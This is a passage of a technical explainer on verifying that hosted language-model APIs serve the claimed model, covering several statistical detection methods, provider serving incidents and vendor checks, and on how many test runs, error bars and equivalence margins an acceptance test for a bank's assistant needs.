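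Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar each. An endpoint is one model as offered by one provider, and these covered four Llama models at nine companies. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit reference, so the auditors didn't penalize ordinary 16-bit serving. Eleven failed. Perplexity's failed every test, and its version of Llama-3 8B gave answers that differed from those of the published weights about as much as answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model.

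These results are out of date because providers have since replaced the models and much of the serving software, but they show that undisclosed differences were common at the time. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimization that alters the output distribution. One was Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. Liang co-founded that company, as the paper discloses, and the team withheld the results from all providers until publication.

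### A test based on ranks

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, need only one answer per prompt from the service. Their test works like the forecasters' rank histogram, with the service's answer in place of the observed weather and the reference model's answers as the ensemble:

1. Send a prompt to the service once, and generate $m = 100$ answers to it with the reference model.
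2. Score all 101 answers by log-rank. At each position, the reference model sorts its vocabulary from the most to the least likely next token, and the rank of a token is its place in that order. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks. An answer whose four tokens rank 1, 1, 3 and 1 scores $\ln(3)/4 \approx 0.27$.
3. Compute the share of reference scores that lie below the service's score. If $s_i$ is the service's score on prompt $i$, $s_{ij}$ are the reference scores, and $U_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties, then
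$$r_i = \frac{1}{m}\Big(\sum_{j} \mathbf{1}\{s_i > s_{ij}\} + U_i \sum_{j} \mathbf{1}\{s_i = s_{ij}\}\Big)$$
4. Repeat this for $n = 100$ prompts. If the service runs the reference model, the values $r_i$ should spread evenly between 0 and 1.
5. Sort the values and measure their distance from an even spread with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:
$$\omega^2 = \frac{1}{12n} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\frac{2i-1}{2n} - r_{(i)}\Big)^2$$

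With four prompts and values of 0.10, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90, the statistic is only 0.02. Values of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.61, which is enough to reject equality at the 5% level. Values bunched near 1 mean the service repeatedly produces tokens that have low probability under the reference model.

A single score can't capture everything about a text, so two different models could in theory produce the same scores. Zhu and colleagues compared five candidate scores in repeated trials and chose log-rank, which separated the models best.

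With 100 requests to the service for each test, the rank test was better than MMD at detecting 4-bit versions of three models and hidden system prompts that unlock forbidden behavior. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral models.

A trial on commercial services exposed a weakness of the Hamming kernel. MMD rejected a Mistral model served by Hugging Face every time, while the rank test rejected it in only 19% of trials. The service omitted the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the MMD rejection rate fell to 21%. A validator who gets a failure from a text-based test should therefore check the raw answers before accusing the provider.

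Both tests also gave too many false alarms when the only change was the type of GPU. MMD rejected in 8% to 14% of trials and the rank test in 6% to 9%, against an intended 5%. The remedy, as in the climate tests, is to measure the false alarm rate on accepted setups instead of relying on the formula.

### Substitutes that answer only some requests

A service may use a different model for only part of its traffic, whether by fault or by design. If the share is $q$, the service's distribution is a mixture of the reference and the substitute:

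$$Q = (1-q)\,P + q\,A$$

where $A$ is the distribution of the substitute. The MMD is a squared distance, so it shrinks with the square of the share:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P, Q) = q^2\,\mathrm{MMD}(P, A)$$

If one request in ten goes to the substitute, the distance falls to 1% of its original value, and the auditor needs roughly a hundred times as many samples to detect it. Zhu and colleagues measured the loss of power by averaging each test's power over all shares of requests sent to the substitute, from zero to one. Against the 4-bit models, the rank test averaged 0.39 to 0.64 and MMD averaged 0.21 to 0.63, even though these averages include cases where the substitute gave nearly every answer.

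The share can also depend on the prompt. A dishonest provider that recognized test prompts could answer them with the genuine model, so Zhu and colleagues use prompts from real conversations, which look like ordinary traffic. They did not test their method against a provider that knows exactly how it works. The bank's validator can similarly disguise its questions by sending them through normal customer accounts, mixed with real traffic.

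### Watching a service over time

An audit describes a service on one day. Repeating it every hour with MMD would cost about \$146 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduced this cost to \$0.14. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and record the logarithms of the probabilities (log-probabilities) that the model gave to its leading candidates for that token.

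These values fluctuate from request to request because of numerical noise, so an exact comparison would fail. The method averages each token's log-probability over a set of requests before and after a possible change. With $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ as the two averages for token $i$, and $n$ tokens in all, the test statistic is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\big|$$

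A permutation test then gives the p-value, as it does for MMD.

A log-probability carries far more information than a sampled token. If the chance of a token falls from 50% to 47%, it takes thousands of sampled tokens to be sure of the drop, while the log-probability shows it at once, apart from the noise. In an experiment with 290 altered versions of five small models, tracking log-probabilities could often detect a single step of further training. Its AUC was 0.915, compared with 0.670 for MMD. The AUC is the probability that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. All methods had trouble with LoRA, a form of training that makes much smaller changes to the weights.

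Chauvin and colleagues also sampled 189 commercial endpoints hourly for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the 37 involved open-weight models, whose users might expect the most stability. Because no one outside the companies could confirm these changes, the researchers counted a change only if the statistic rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

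The method can't identify what changed, and in one case the change it detected was probably a superficial one in how the service converts tokens to text. It also works only if the provider returns log-probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to the models of more than 60 providers, only 23% of the reachable endpoints did.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (February 2026), Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues removed the need for log-probabilities. They look for border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token. Suppose the two tokens have equal logits, so each has a 50% chance, and a small change in the weights raises one logit by 0.05. That token's chance rises to 51% at temperature 1, but to 99% at temperature 0.01. If a prompt has one clearly most likely token, it doesn't reveal the change at low temperature, because the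 model outputs that token both before and after.

An auditor can find border inputs without knowing anything about the model. The auditor sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get different replies, then collects fifty more replies to each as the reference. A later check needs only three replies to each of five border inputs, and it detects a change when the replies shift toward one of the tied tokens. In tests on altered open-weight models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 at about one-thirtieth of the cost of the best alternative that uses only tokens.

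The researchers found border inputs on 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice by Together AI, which on 29 January had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. This match is better evidence than the earlier study's unconfirmed alarms, but it is a single case of a very large change.

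A near-tie is also where rounding and server load most easily change a reply. Chauvin and colleagues deliberately count infrastructure changes as changes, and reported only shifts that lasted at least four days. A validator who wants to know whether the weights have changed needs other evidence to rule out a new kernel or GPU type.

### Checking each token with a shared seed

All these tests allow for random variation and look across many answers for differences it doesn't explain. DiFR, a method Karvonen and colleagues published in November 2025, removes most of the variation instead. The verifier has the seed, so it can reconstruct the Gumbel-Max noise and work out which token the software should have chosen.

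The verifier feeds the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass, which is faster than generating it again. At each position, it finds the token $\hat t$ with the highest total of logit and scaled noise. If the service actually returned token $t^*$, the score for that position is

$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

The gap between the two totals is zero if the service returned the token the verifier expected. Take the earlier example, in which "not", "eligible" and "likely" have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. At temperature 1, suppose the noise brings their totals to −0.16, −0.21 and −2.20. The verifier expects "not", which has the highest total. If the service returned "eligible", the gap is only 0.05, and rounding could explain it. If it returned "likely", the gap is 2.04, which points to a different model, seed or sampling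 method. The verifier caps extreme gaps, averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with those from setups it accepts.

More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest providers and the verifier. Against this baseline, the method detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens, about the length of one long reply. Subtler changes took more text to detect, for example roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens when the model's cached data was stored in an 8-bit format.

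Karvonen and colleagues also argue that distributional tests are easier to fool, because many different sets of answers have the same statistics. In one experiment, adjusting a single sampling setting on a quantized model defeated a detector that used only the average token probability, but the seed-based check still worked. The seed-based check should also handle partial substitution better. If 300 tokens are enough to expose a substitute, the verifier can judge each long answer separately, so genuine answers don't dilute the evidence. If one answer in ten comes from the substitute, a random sample of 30 answers has a 96% chance of including at least one from it, though the verifier then needs a strict threshold for each answer to avoid false alarms.

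This precision requires a lot of cooperation, because the verifier needs the weights, the seed and the exact sampling procedure. Anyone can already use the method on open-weight models at temperature zero, where there is no noise to reconstruct, but this leaves requests at other temperatures unchecked. Karvonen and colleagues did not evaluate the method with speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check.

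### Comparing a model with a formal specification

The reference can be a weighted automaton instead of another language model. A weighted automaton is a machine with a finite number of states that assigns a probability to every possible text. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, October 2026) compares an unknown distribution with the distribution of a weighted automaton, which is known exactly. The automaton can also be analyzed mathematically in ways that a language model can't.

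The distance between the model's distribution $P$ and the known distribution $Q$ is the sum of the differences over all texts:

$$\|P-Q\|_1 = \sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

The test should accept if this distance is below a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and reject if it is above, with probability at least $1-\delta$. No finite sample can separate a distance just below the tolerance from one just above it, so the underlying test on a finite set of texts distinguishes distances below $\varepsilon/3$ from those above $\varepsilon$, with no guarantee in between.

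The algorithm first picks a length beyond which the reference puts almost no probability. It rejects the model if too many answers are longer than this, and otherwise compares the shorter ones. If $k$ is the number of possible texts up to that length, the required sample size grows as

$$\frac{\sqrt{k}}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{k}{\log k}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

However, $k$ grows exponentially with text length. Llama 3's vocabulary already allows 16 billion texts of two tokens. The accompanying method for turning a language model into an automaton covers only a simplified one-layer model, and Agarwal and colleagues have not run their approach on real models.

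MMD needs only a few hundred answers because it isn't designed to detect every possible difference. A validator with a formal reference can also accept less sensitivity in exchange for fewer runs, by sorting the answers into a few categories. The loan assistant's replies might be sorted into "eligible", "not yet" and "ask an adviser", so $k$ would be three. The bank could then specify the acceptable probabilities for each question, and a standard statistical test would need only a modest number of runs.

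### What access each method needs

| Method | What the service must provide | What the validator must have |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | Answers | Answers from the reference, new or stored |
| Rank-based test | One answer per prompt | The reference model's weights |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities for one token | Earlier readings from the same service |
| Border inputs | The first token, at or near temperature zero | Earlier replies from the same service |
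| Seed-based checking (DiFR) | Answers, the seed and the sampling procedure | The reference model's weights |
| Test against an automaton | Answers | A complete formal specification |

Outside validators have few options for testing the leading closed models. If the bank's assistant runs on GPT-6 Astra, the validator has no weights, log-probabilities, temperature setting or reliable seed, and can only run MMD against stored answers or compare chosen features. The provider can use every method in the table that relies on weights or seeds, and could give an independent auditor the access to do the same. A validator has more options with an open-weight assistant, because a trusted copy of the model makes the rank-based test possible and, with a known seed, DiFR too.

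### Anthropic's serving bugs

In August and early September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's serving systems made Claude's answers worse for some users. Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), reports that the company had identified the causes by 12 September and closed the incident five days later. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

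One of the three infrastructure bugs behind Claude's performance issues sent requests to the wrong servers. According to snowan's notes on Anthropic's account, in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, it began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, rising to 16% in the worst hour. Another bug produced odd characters and broken code. A third interfered with the choice of tokens, and Karvonen and colleagues describe it as keeping the most likely ones from being drawn. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) adds that the company serves Claude on three hardware platforms, and that reports of the problems at first looked like normal variation in performance.

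Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic stressing that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. The motive makes no difference to an equality test, because a routing bug that affects 16% of requests creates the same kind of mixture as a deliberate substitution. That mixture leaves less than 3% of the MMD between the two sets of servers. When the bug affects 0.8% of requests, almost none of the MMD remains, so an outside test of ordinary size would probably have missed the bug in early August.

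Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", which means that a user whose request had gone to a wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Some users therefore got bad answers repeatedly, while others saw none. A validator using a single connection might have reached only healthy servers, even with a thousand questions. Validators of a hosted model should therefore test it through several accounts, regions and sessions, and compare the results between them before pooling them.

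A different kind of failure followed in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its programming assistant to three changes in the product built around the model; the API was unaffected. One change reduced the model's reasoning effort, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that each change reached a different group of users on its own schedule. An equality test on the API would have correctly passed throughout those six weeks. The bank's validator should therefore send questions both directly to the model and through the bank's own website, with its system prompt and any other software in place.

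### Moonshot's checks on its vendors

Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models, and many other companies serve them. *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) reports that the model's performance was inconsistent across these companies and that customers could not easily check it. Moonshot AI released a public test that focuses on tool calls, the structured requests for action that a model sends to other software.

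The test replays a fixed set of conversations against a vendor's endpoint and compares the results with those of Moonshot's own API, as EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains. One measure is whether the vendor's model calls a tool in the same cases as the official one. The test summarizes this as an F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{2a + b + c}$$

Here $a$ counts the cases where both models call a tool, $b$ the cases where only the vendor's model does, and $c$ the cases where only the official model does. A second measure is the share of tool calls that follow the required format. Karvonen and colleagues cite early results in which some vendors reached only 61% to 72% similarity to the official API.

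These figures need a baseline because Moonshot ran its *K2 Vendor Verifier* test of November 2025 at temperature 1.0, where the official model's outputs also vary between runs. Even a perfect copy would sometimes disagree with it. A second run of the official API would show how much disagreement is normal. Moonshot also competes with these vendors in selling access to Kimi, which is a reason for an independent party to repeat the test.

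Some discrepancies had ordinary technical causes. A contributor to the vLLM project at first got very different results from the official ones, even though the weights were correct. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces the problem largely to the chat template, the format that marks who is speaking and which tools are available, which meant the model received the wrong input text.

Moonshot widened its checks when it later released Kimi K2.6. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says that wrong sampling settings explained many of the odd benchmark scores users had reported, but that a gap between Moonshot's API and those of third parties remained widespread. The new suite has six parts. The vendor must first pass a check that it enforces the right settings. Two of the remaining tests use images, one requires long mathematical answers, one covers tool calls and one has the model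 work as a programming agent. The suite includes long answers because some faults in cached data and some damage from quantization don't show up in short ones. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

This approach is less general than MMD but makes faults easier to diagnose. A significant MMD shows that two distributions differ but gives an engineer little idea of the cause, whereas a failure that appears only in long answers suggests a problem with cached data or quantization. However, the suite can miss a fault that none of its six parts exercises.

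### A faithful copy of a bad model

A served model can differ from its reference without being worse. In the 2024 audit, Gao and colleagues compared the MMD between pairs of endpoints with the difference in their accuracy on programming problems. The MMD accounted for only about 39% of the variation in that difference. Some pairs produced very different text but were almost equally accurate, often because both were nearly always wrong in different ways. Whether a detected difference matters depends on the bank's equivalence margin.

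A match doesn't measure quality either. If the approved assistant misreads the two-year rule, a perfect copy misreads it too. The copy's MMD from the original is still zero, its ranks are evenly spread, and every token agrees with the one the verifier expected. To find the error, someone has to compare the answers with the bank's lending rules.

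## How many runs a pass or fail verdict needs

The validator checks each of the assistant's replies against the lending rules and marks the run as a pass or a failure. The bank then needs a rule for reaching a decision from a batch of these results. Huo and colleagues note that there is no widely accepted standard for how much testing an agent needs, and that teams choose failure thresholds project by project. But once the bank has decided what failure rate it can tolerate and how sure it wants to be, it can use probability theory to calculate the number of runs.

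### Runs without a failure

If the assistant fails in a fraction $p$ of runs, and the runs are independent, it passes $n$ runs in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. Suppose the bank tolerates a failure rate of 1%. A strict validator presumes that the assistant fails at least that often, and wants at most a 5% chance of passing it by luck if it does. The simplest test requires every run to pass, and it needs

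$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For $p$ = 1% this gives 299 runs. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 runs, and below 0.01% about 30,000. Since $\ln 0.05$ is close to −3, the number of runs is roughly $3/p$.

The cost of testing depends on what each run involves. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), which presents a framework for testing agents, puts a complex run on a leading model at \$5 to \$15. At that price, 299 runs would cost \$1,500 to \$4,500, and 30,000 would cost at least \$150,000. The simple tasks in the paper's experiments cost about 3 cents each. A run of a chatbot that answers loan questions costs closer to 3 cents than to \$5, so the bank could afford to test it for failures as rare as one in ten thousand. For much rarer failures, or for expensive agents, validators have to extrapolate from failures they can observe.

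### What the supplier risks

The 299-run plan protects the bank, but it can reject a supplier's assistant that meets the bank's requirement. An assistant that fails in 0.5% of runs, half the rate the bank allows, has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 299 runs, and one failure is enough to reject it.

Allowing some failures makes the plan fairer but longer. With one failure allowed, the validator needs 473 runs to keep the same protection for the bank. All the plans below pass an assistant with a 1% failure rate at most 5% of the time:

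| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance of rejection if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of rejection if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 78% | 26% |
| 1 | 473 | 68% | 8% |
| 2 | 628 | 61% | 3% |
| 22 | about 3,140 | 5% | almost 0% |

The last plan gives both sides the same 5% risk but needs more than ten times as many runs as the first. A supplier who expects a test that allows no failures has to build an assistant far better than the stated limit. Even at a true failure rate of 0.017%, the assistant would fail the 299-run plan 5% of the time.

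The validator has to choose the plan before the first run. Someone who plans 299 runs, sees one failure and then extends the test to 473 gives the assistant a second chance to pass, so the 5% limit no longer holds.

### Error bars on small samples

A pass or fail verdict hides how close the result was, so the validator should also report a range for the success rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought standard methods for this from other sciences to language models. For $n$ independent questions with observed success rate $\hat p$, the standard error, which measures how far the observed rate typically falls from the true one, is

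$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

and the 95% confidence interval is $\hat p \pm 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$. This relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results are approximately normally distributed.

The approximation is poor for small tests. If an assistant passes all 20 of its runs, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, though 20 runs can't prove that it never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked the formula on simulated tests with known success rates. The 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Bootstrapping, which estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results, had the same problem.

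They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. If $x$ of the $n$ runs pass, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{1}{n+z^2}\left(x + \frac{z^2}{2} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{x\,(n-x)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4}}\,\right), \qquad z = 1.96$$

For 20 passes out of 20, the interval for the true pass rate runs from 84% to 100%. Miller recommends tests of about 1,000 questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept the simple formula for tests with thousands, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to.

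For acceptance tests with very few failures, the older exact method is safer than Wilson's. Bowyer and colleagues consider exact intervals too wide, but they averaged over success rates from 0 to 100%, and the bank cares about rates close to 100%. With a one-sided Wilson bound, the bank would conclude that the failure rate is below 1% after 268 failure-free runs. An assistant that fails 1% of the time has a 6.8% chance of completing 268 runs without a failure, more than the 5% the bank agreed to. The 299-run plan uses the exact method.

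### Comparing two versions

Differences between versions take more runs than most people expect. To tell a success rate $p_1$ from a rate $p_2$ with a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, the validator needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

runs of each version. For 90% against 85%, that is about 680. The difference appears squared in the denominator, so telling 90% from 89% takes about 14,700.

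Giving both versions the same questions can reduce these numbers a lot. Questions that are hard for one version are usually hard for the other, and a question that both get right or both get wrong doesn't help show which is better. Suppose that on 7% of the questions only the old version passes, and on 2% only the new one does. The difference is still 5 points, but about 275 questions are now enough, because the versions' results differ on only 9% of them. Miller calls this a "free" gain in precision and recommends it whenever two models answer the same questions. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference between two models with moderately correlated scores takes 969 questions.

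### More prompts or more repeats

The formulas so far count independent runs, but a validator can make 1,000 runs with 1,000 prompts or with 100 prompts asked ten times each. These designs are not equally informative. The variance of one customer's result has a part between prompts, $B$, and a part between runs of the same prompt, $W$. With $m$ prompts and $k$ repeats of each, the variance of the average score is

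$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{B}{m} + \frac{W}{mk}$$

Repeats shrink only the second term. Take $B = 0.10$ and $W = 0.06$, which could describe an assistant that is right 80% of the time:

| Prompts | Repeats | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.040 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.033 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.013 |

Running the same 100 prompts ten times as often barely improves the estimate, and even unlimited repeats would leave the standard error at 0.032. Using the extra runs on new prompts instead cuts the original standard error by two-thirds.

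The failure-free test has the same weakness. Suppose 3% of customers' questions always get a wrong answer and the rest never do. If the validator asks 30 questions ten times each, all 300 runs pass with probability $0.97^{30}$, or 40%, although the failure rate is three times the bank's limit. With 299 different questions, the chance of passing is about one in 9,000. To support a claim about customers' questions in general, the validator therefore needs 299 separately drawn questions, since running a single question 299 times supports a claim about that question only.

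Repeats are still worth buying when prompts are expensive. If each new prompt costs $c_p$ and each run costs $c_r$, the cheapest design for a given precision uses

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{W}{B}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_r}}$$

repeats. If the lending officer's verdict on a new question costs \$5, and a graded run costs 5 cents, that is about eight repeats, and it costs 28% less than asking each question once. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), which nine countries and the European Union produced for independent evaluators, advises several trials per question and leaves their number to the evaluator's budget.

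Lowering the temperature is no substitute for more prompts, because it can turn variance between runs into $B$, which repeats can't reduce. In Miller's example with true-or-false questions, the model's chances of being right at temperature 1 are spread evenly between 0 and 100% across questions. Lowering the temperature to 0 triples $B$ from 1/12 to 1/4.

$B$ matters only if the score is meant to describe more than the questions in the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers only the test questions, from generalized accuracy, which covers the wider population of similar questions. For benchmark accuracy the prompts are fixed, so the term $B/m$ disappears. In the example with 100 prompts and ten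 repeats, the standard error falls from 0.033 to 0.008. A supplier could honestly report the smaller figure, and a bank could easily mistake it for the standard error of the model's accuracy on its customers' questions.

Keller and colleagues also fit a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each language model's ability together. This narrows the interval for generalized accuracy but requires further assumptions about the data. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, gives an example of why the split between $B$ and $W$ is worth estimating. A group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables and one about formal logic. On the table problems, the models were more consistent from run to run but varied more between questions. More repeats would therefore help more on the logic problems, and more questions would help more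 on the table problems.

### Questions that resemble each other

Different prompts aren't always independent either. If the validator writes 20 scenarios and rewords each ten times to get 200 questions, the ten versions of each scenario probably share the same difficulties. Miller measured this effect on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was 0.44 points when the calculation treated the questions as independent and 1.34 points, about three times as large, when it allowed for the shared passages.

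Survey statisticians describe the loss with the design effect. If $V$ questions come from each source, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of two questions from the same source, the variance of the average grows by the factor

$$1 + (V-1)\rho$$

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the formula on a small mathematics model. The problems came from templates that each generate many variants of one school exercise, and $\rho$ was 0.74. With ten variants per template, the design effect is 7.7, so 100 problems carry about as much information as 13 independent ones. Across repeated tests of 100 problems, the standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 when they came from ten. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score in only 51% of the ten-template tests.

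That standard deviation grew 3.5-fold, although the formula predicts 2.8-fold. Qiu attributes the difference to the limited number of templates. A test that uses 100 of them covers much of the total, so it is more precise than the formula predicts. A version of the formula that corrects for this matched the measurements almost exactly.

The correlation can also be much weaker. Qiu examined the public results of 129 coding agents on a benchmark with tasks from 12 software projects and found that $\rho$ was typically about 0.04. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random.

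A test with few sources provides too little data on the spread between sources to correct its own interval. Resampling whole templates from the same test gave only 85% coverage with ten templates, and resampling whole projects gave no coverage when every task came from one project. Qiu instead estimated $\rho$ from earlier results on other questions and widened the intervals accordingly, which brought coverage for average success rates to between 93% and 98%. The bank's validator can do the same with the results from the March approval, provided the earlier questions also came in groups.

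### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

Fixing the number of runs in advance wastes runs on assistants that are obviously good or bad. But checking the results along the way and stopping when they seem convincing raises the false alarm rate of an ordinary test. If a validator applies a test with a 5% false alarm rate at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first rejection, the real false alarm rate is about 19%.

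The statistician Abraham Wald worked out a rule in the 1940s that allows a decision after every run. The validator names a good success rate, say 95%, and an unacceptable one, say 90%, and keeps a running total of the evidence. After each run, the total changes by the logarithm of how much more likely that result is at 90% than at 95%:

$$\text{pass: } \ln\frac{0.90}{0.95} \approx -0.054 \qquad\qquad \text{failure: } \ln\frac{0.10}{0.05} \approx +0.693$$

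If $\alpha$ is the permitted chance of rejecting a good assistant, and $\beta$ is the permitted chance of accepting an unacceptable one, the validator accepts when the total falls to $\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$ and rejects when it rises to $\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 5%, the limits are −2.94 and +2.94.

Fifty-five straight passes are enough to accept the assistant. Each failure adds about 13 to the number of passes needed, and five failures at the start are enough to reject it. On average, the test takes about 160 runs if the true success rate is 95% and about 130 if it is 90%, compared with about 290 for a plan with a fixed number of runs and the same error rates. No other test with these error rates needs fewer runs on average at either of those success rates.

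The test saves fewer runs for assistants in between. At a true rate near 93%, the total has no clear trend, and the test takes about 230 runs on average and sometimes far more than 290. Validators therefore set a maximum number of runs and need a verdict for tests that reach it. They also have to randomize the prompt order, because a test that starts with 55 easy questions would end before it reached a hard one.

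### AgentAssay and the third verdict

AgentAssay (Bhardwaj, March 2026) is for developers who need to know whether an agent has got worse after a change. It uses Wald's rule and adds "inconclusive" to pass and fail. In the version with a fixed number of runs, the agent passes if the whole Wilson interval lies at or above the required success rate and fails if the whole interval lies below it. Otherwise the verdict is inconclusive and a person reviews it. With a required rate of 85%, the verdict for an agent that succeeds in 90% of its runs is inconclusive after 50 or 100 runs and a pass after 200.

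The third verdict improves on rules that force a pass or fail answer from a small sample. The evidence is much weaker for AgentAssay's other main claim, that it cuts the cost of testing by a factor of 5 to 20 with the same error rates. That figure comes from multiplying five savings, such as reusing old runs and replacing some runs of an expensive model with runs of a cheap one. Bhardwaj assigns each saving a "typical range" instead of measuring it.

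The main experiment compared five testing methods on ten combinations of a model and a task, 25 times each. Every agent passed every run. Under Wald's rule, an unbroken series of passes always ends the test after the same number of runs, here 22, so the reported 78% reduction from a fixed 100 runs follows from arithmetic. This result shows that a flawless agent passes quickly, but not whether the test would catch a faulty one. Both pass-or-fail methods had a reported power of zero because there was no fall in the success rate to detect.

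AgentAssay also summarizes each run as a "behavioral fingerprint", a list of numbers such as how often the agent used each tool and how much text it wrote. Bhardwaj reports 86% power for tests on these fingerprints. But the paper describes no deliberate change to the agents in this comparison, so the detections could have been real changes or false alarms. Experiments with known faults were still in preparation.

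The full system's reported 100% saving came from analyzing stored runs instead of making new ones. Under Bhardwaj's own theory, this method can't answer the most important question, whether a new version is worse, because a new version has no stored runs and a developer has to run it to find out.

### Finding no difference is not the same as finding none exists

Suppose the old assistant passed 90 of 100 runs and the new one passed 84. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the new version could easily be much worse, because a 90% confidence interval for the drop runs from −2 to 14 percentage points. A small enough test will rarely find a significant difference even when the update is bad, so a nonsignificant result doesn't show that the update changed nothing.

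Very large tests have the opposite fault. With 20,000 runs of each version, even a drop from 90% to 89.3% is statistically significant.

An equivalence margin solves both problems, because the validator then has to show that the real difference is smaller than the margin. The usual procedure checks whether the whole 90% interval lies within the margin, which limits the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence to 5%. With a margin of 5 points:

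| Runs of each version | Old | New | 90% interval for the drop, in points | Significant difference? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 84% | −2 to 14 | No | Undecided |
| 1,000 | 90% | 89% | −1 to 3 | No | Equivalent |
| 20,000 | 90% | 89.3% | 0.2 to 1.2 | Yes | Equivalent |
| 1,000 | 90% | 82% | 5.5 to 10.5 | Yes | Worse |

The first two rows get the same answer from an ordinary test and different verdicts from an equivalence test. So do the last two.

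If both versions have a true success rate of 90%, the validator needs about 620 runs of each for an 80% chance of showing that their rates are within 5 percentage points of each other, and about 3,850 runs of each for a margin of 2 points. If an improvement is acceptable, the bank can test only that the new version isn't worse by more than the margin. With a 5-point margin, that takes about 450 runs of each version.

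AgentAssay's rule for comparing versions has no such margin. It passes the new version if the difference isn't significant and the test had enough power to detect a drop of a chosen target size. The power requirement prevents a pass from a tiny sample. But with 215 runs of each version and a target of 10 points, the rule can pass a version that did 5 points worse, even though the data are still consistent with a drop of slightly more than 10. In large samples, even a trivial drop can be significant. The rule returns "fail" only if the drop is also at least as large as the target, so the result for a significant but trivial drop is "inconclusive", and collecting more runs will never resolve it.

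A margin that suits the overall success rate can be far too wide for serious errors. If the assistant discloses private data in 1% of runs, a 5-point margin would allow that rate to rise to 6%. The bank has to set a separate margin, or an absolute limit, for each kind of failure that matters on its own. The validator then has to correct for the number of tests, as climate modellers do.

### When the grader makes mistakes

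All these calculations assume that someone knows whether each reply was right. With thousands of replies, that someone is usually another language model, and its errors distort the count. Let $s$ be the share of wrong replies that the grader catches and $f$ the share of right replies that it wrongly marks as failures. If the assistant's true failure rate is $p$, the grader reports

$$r = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

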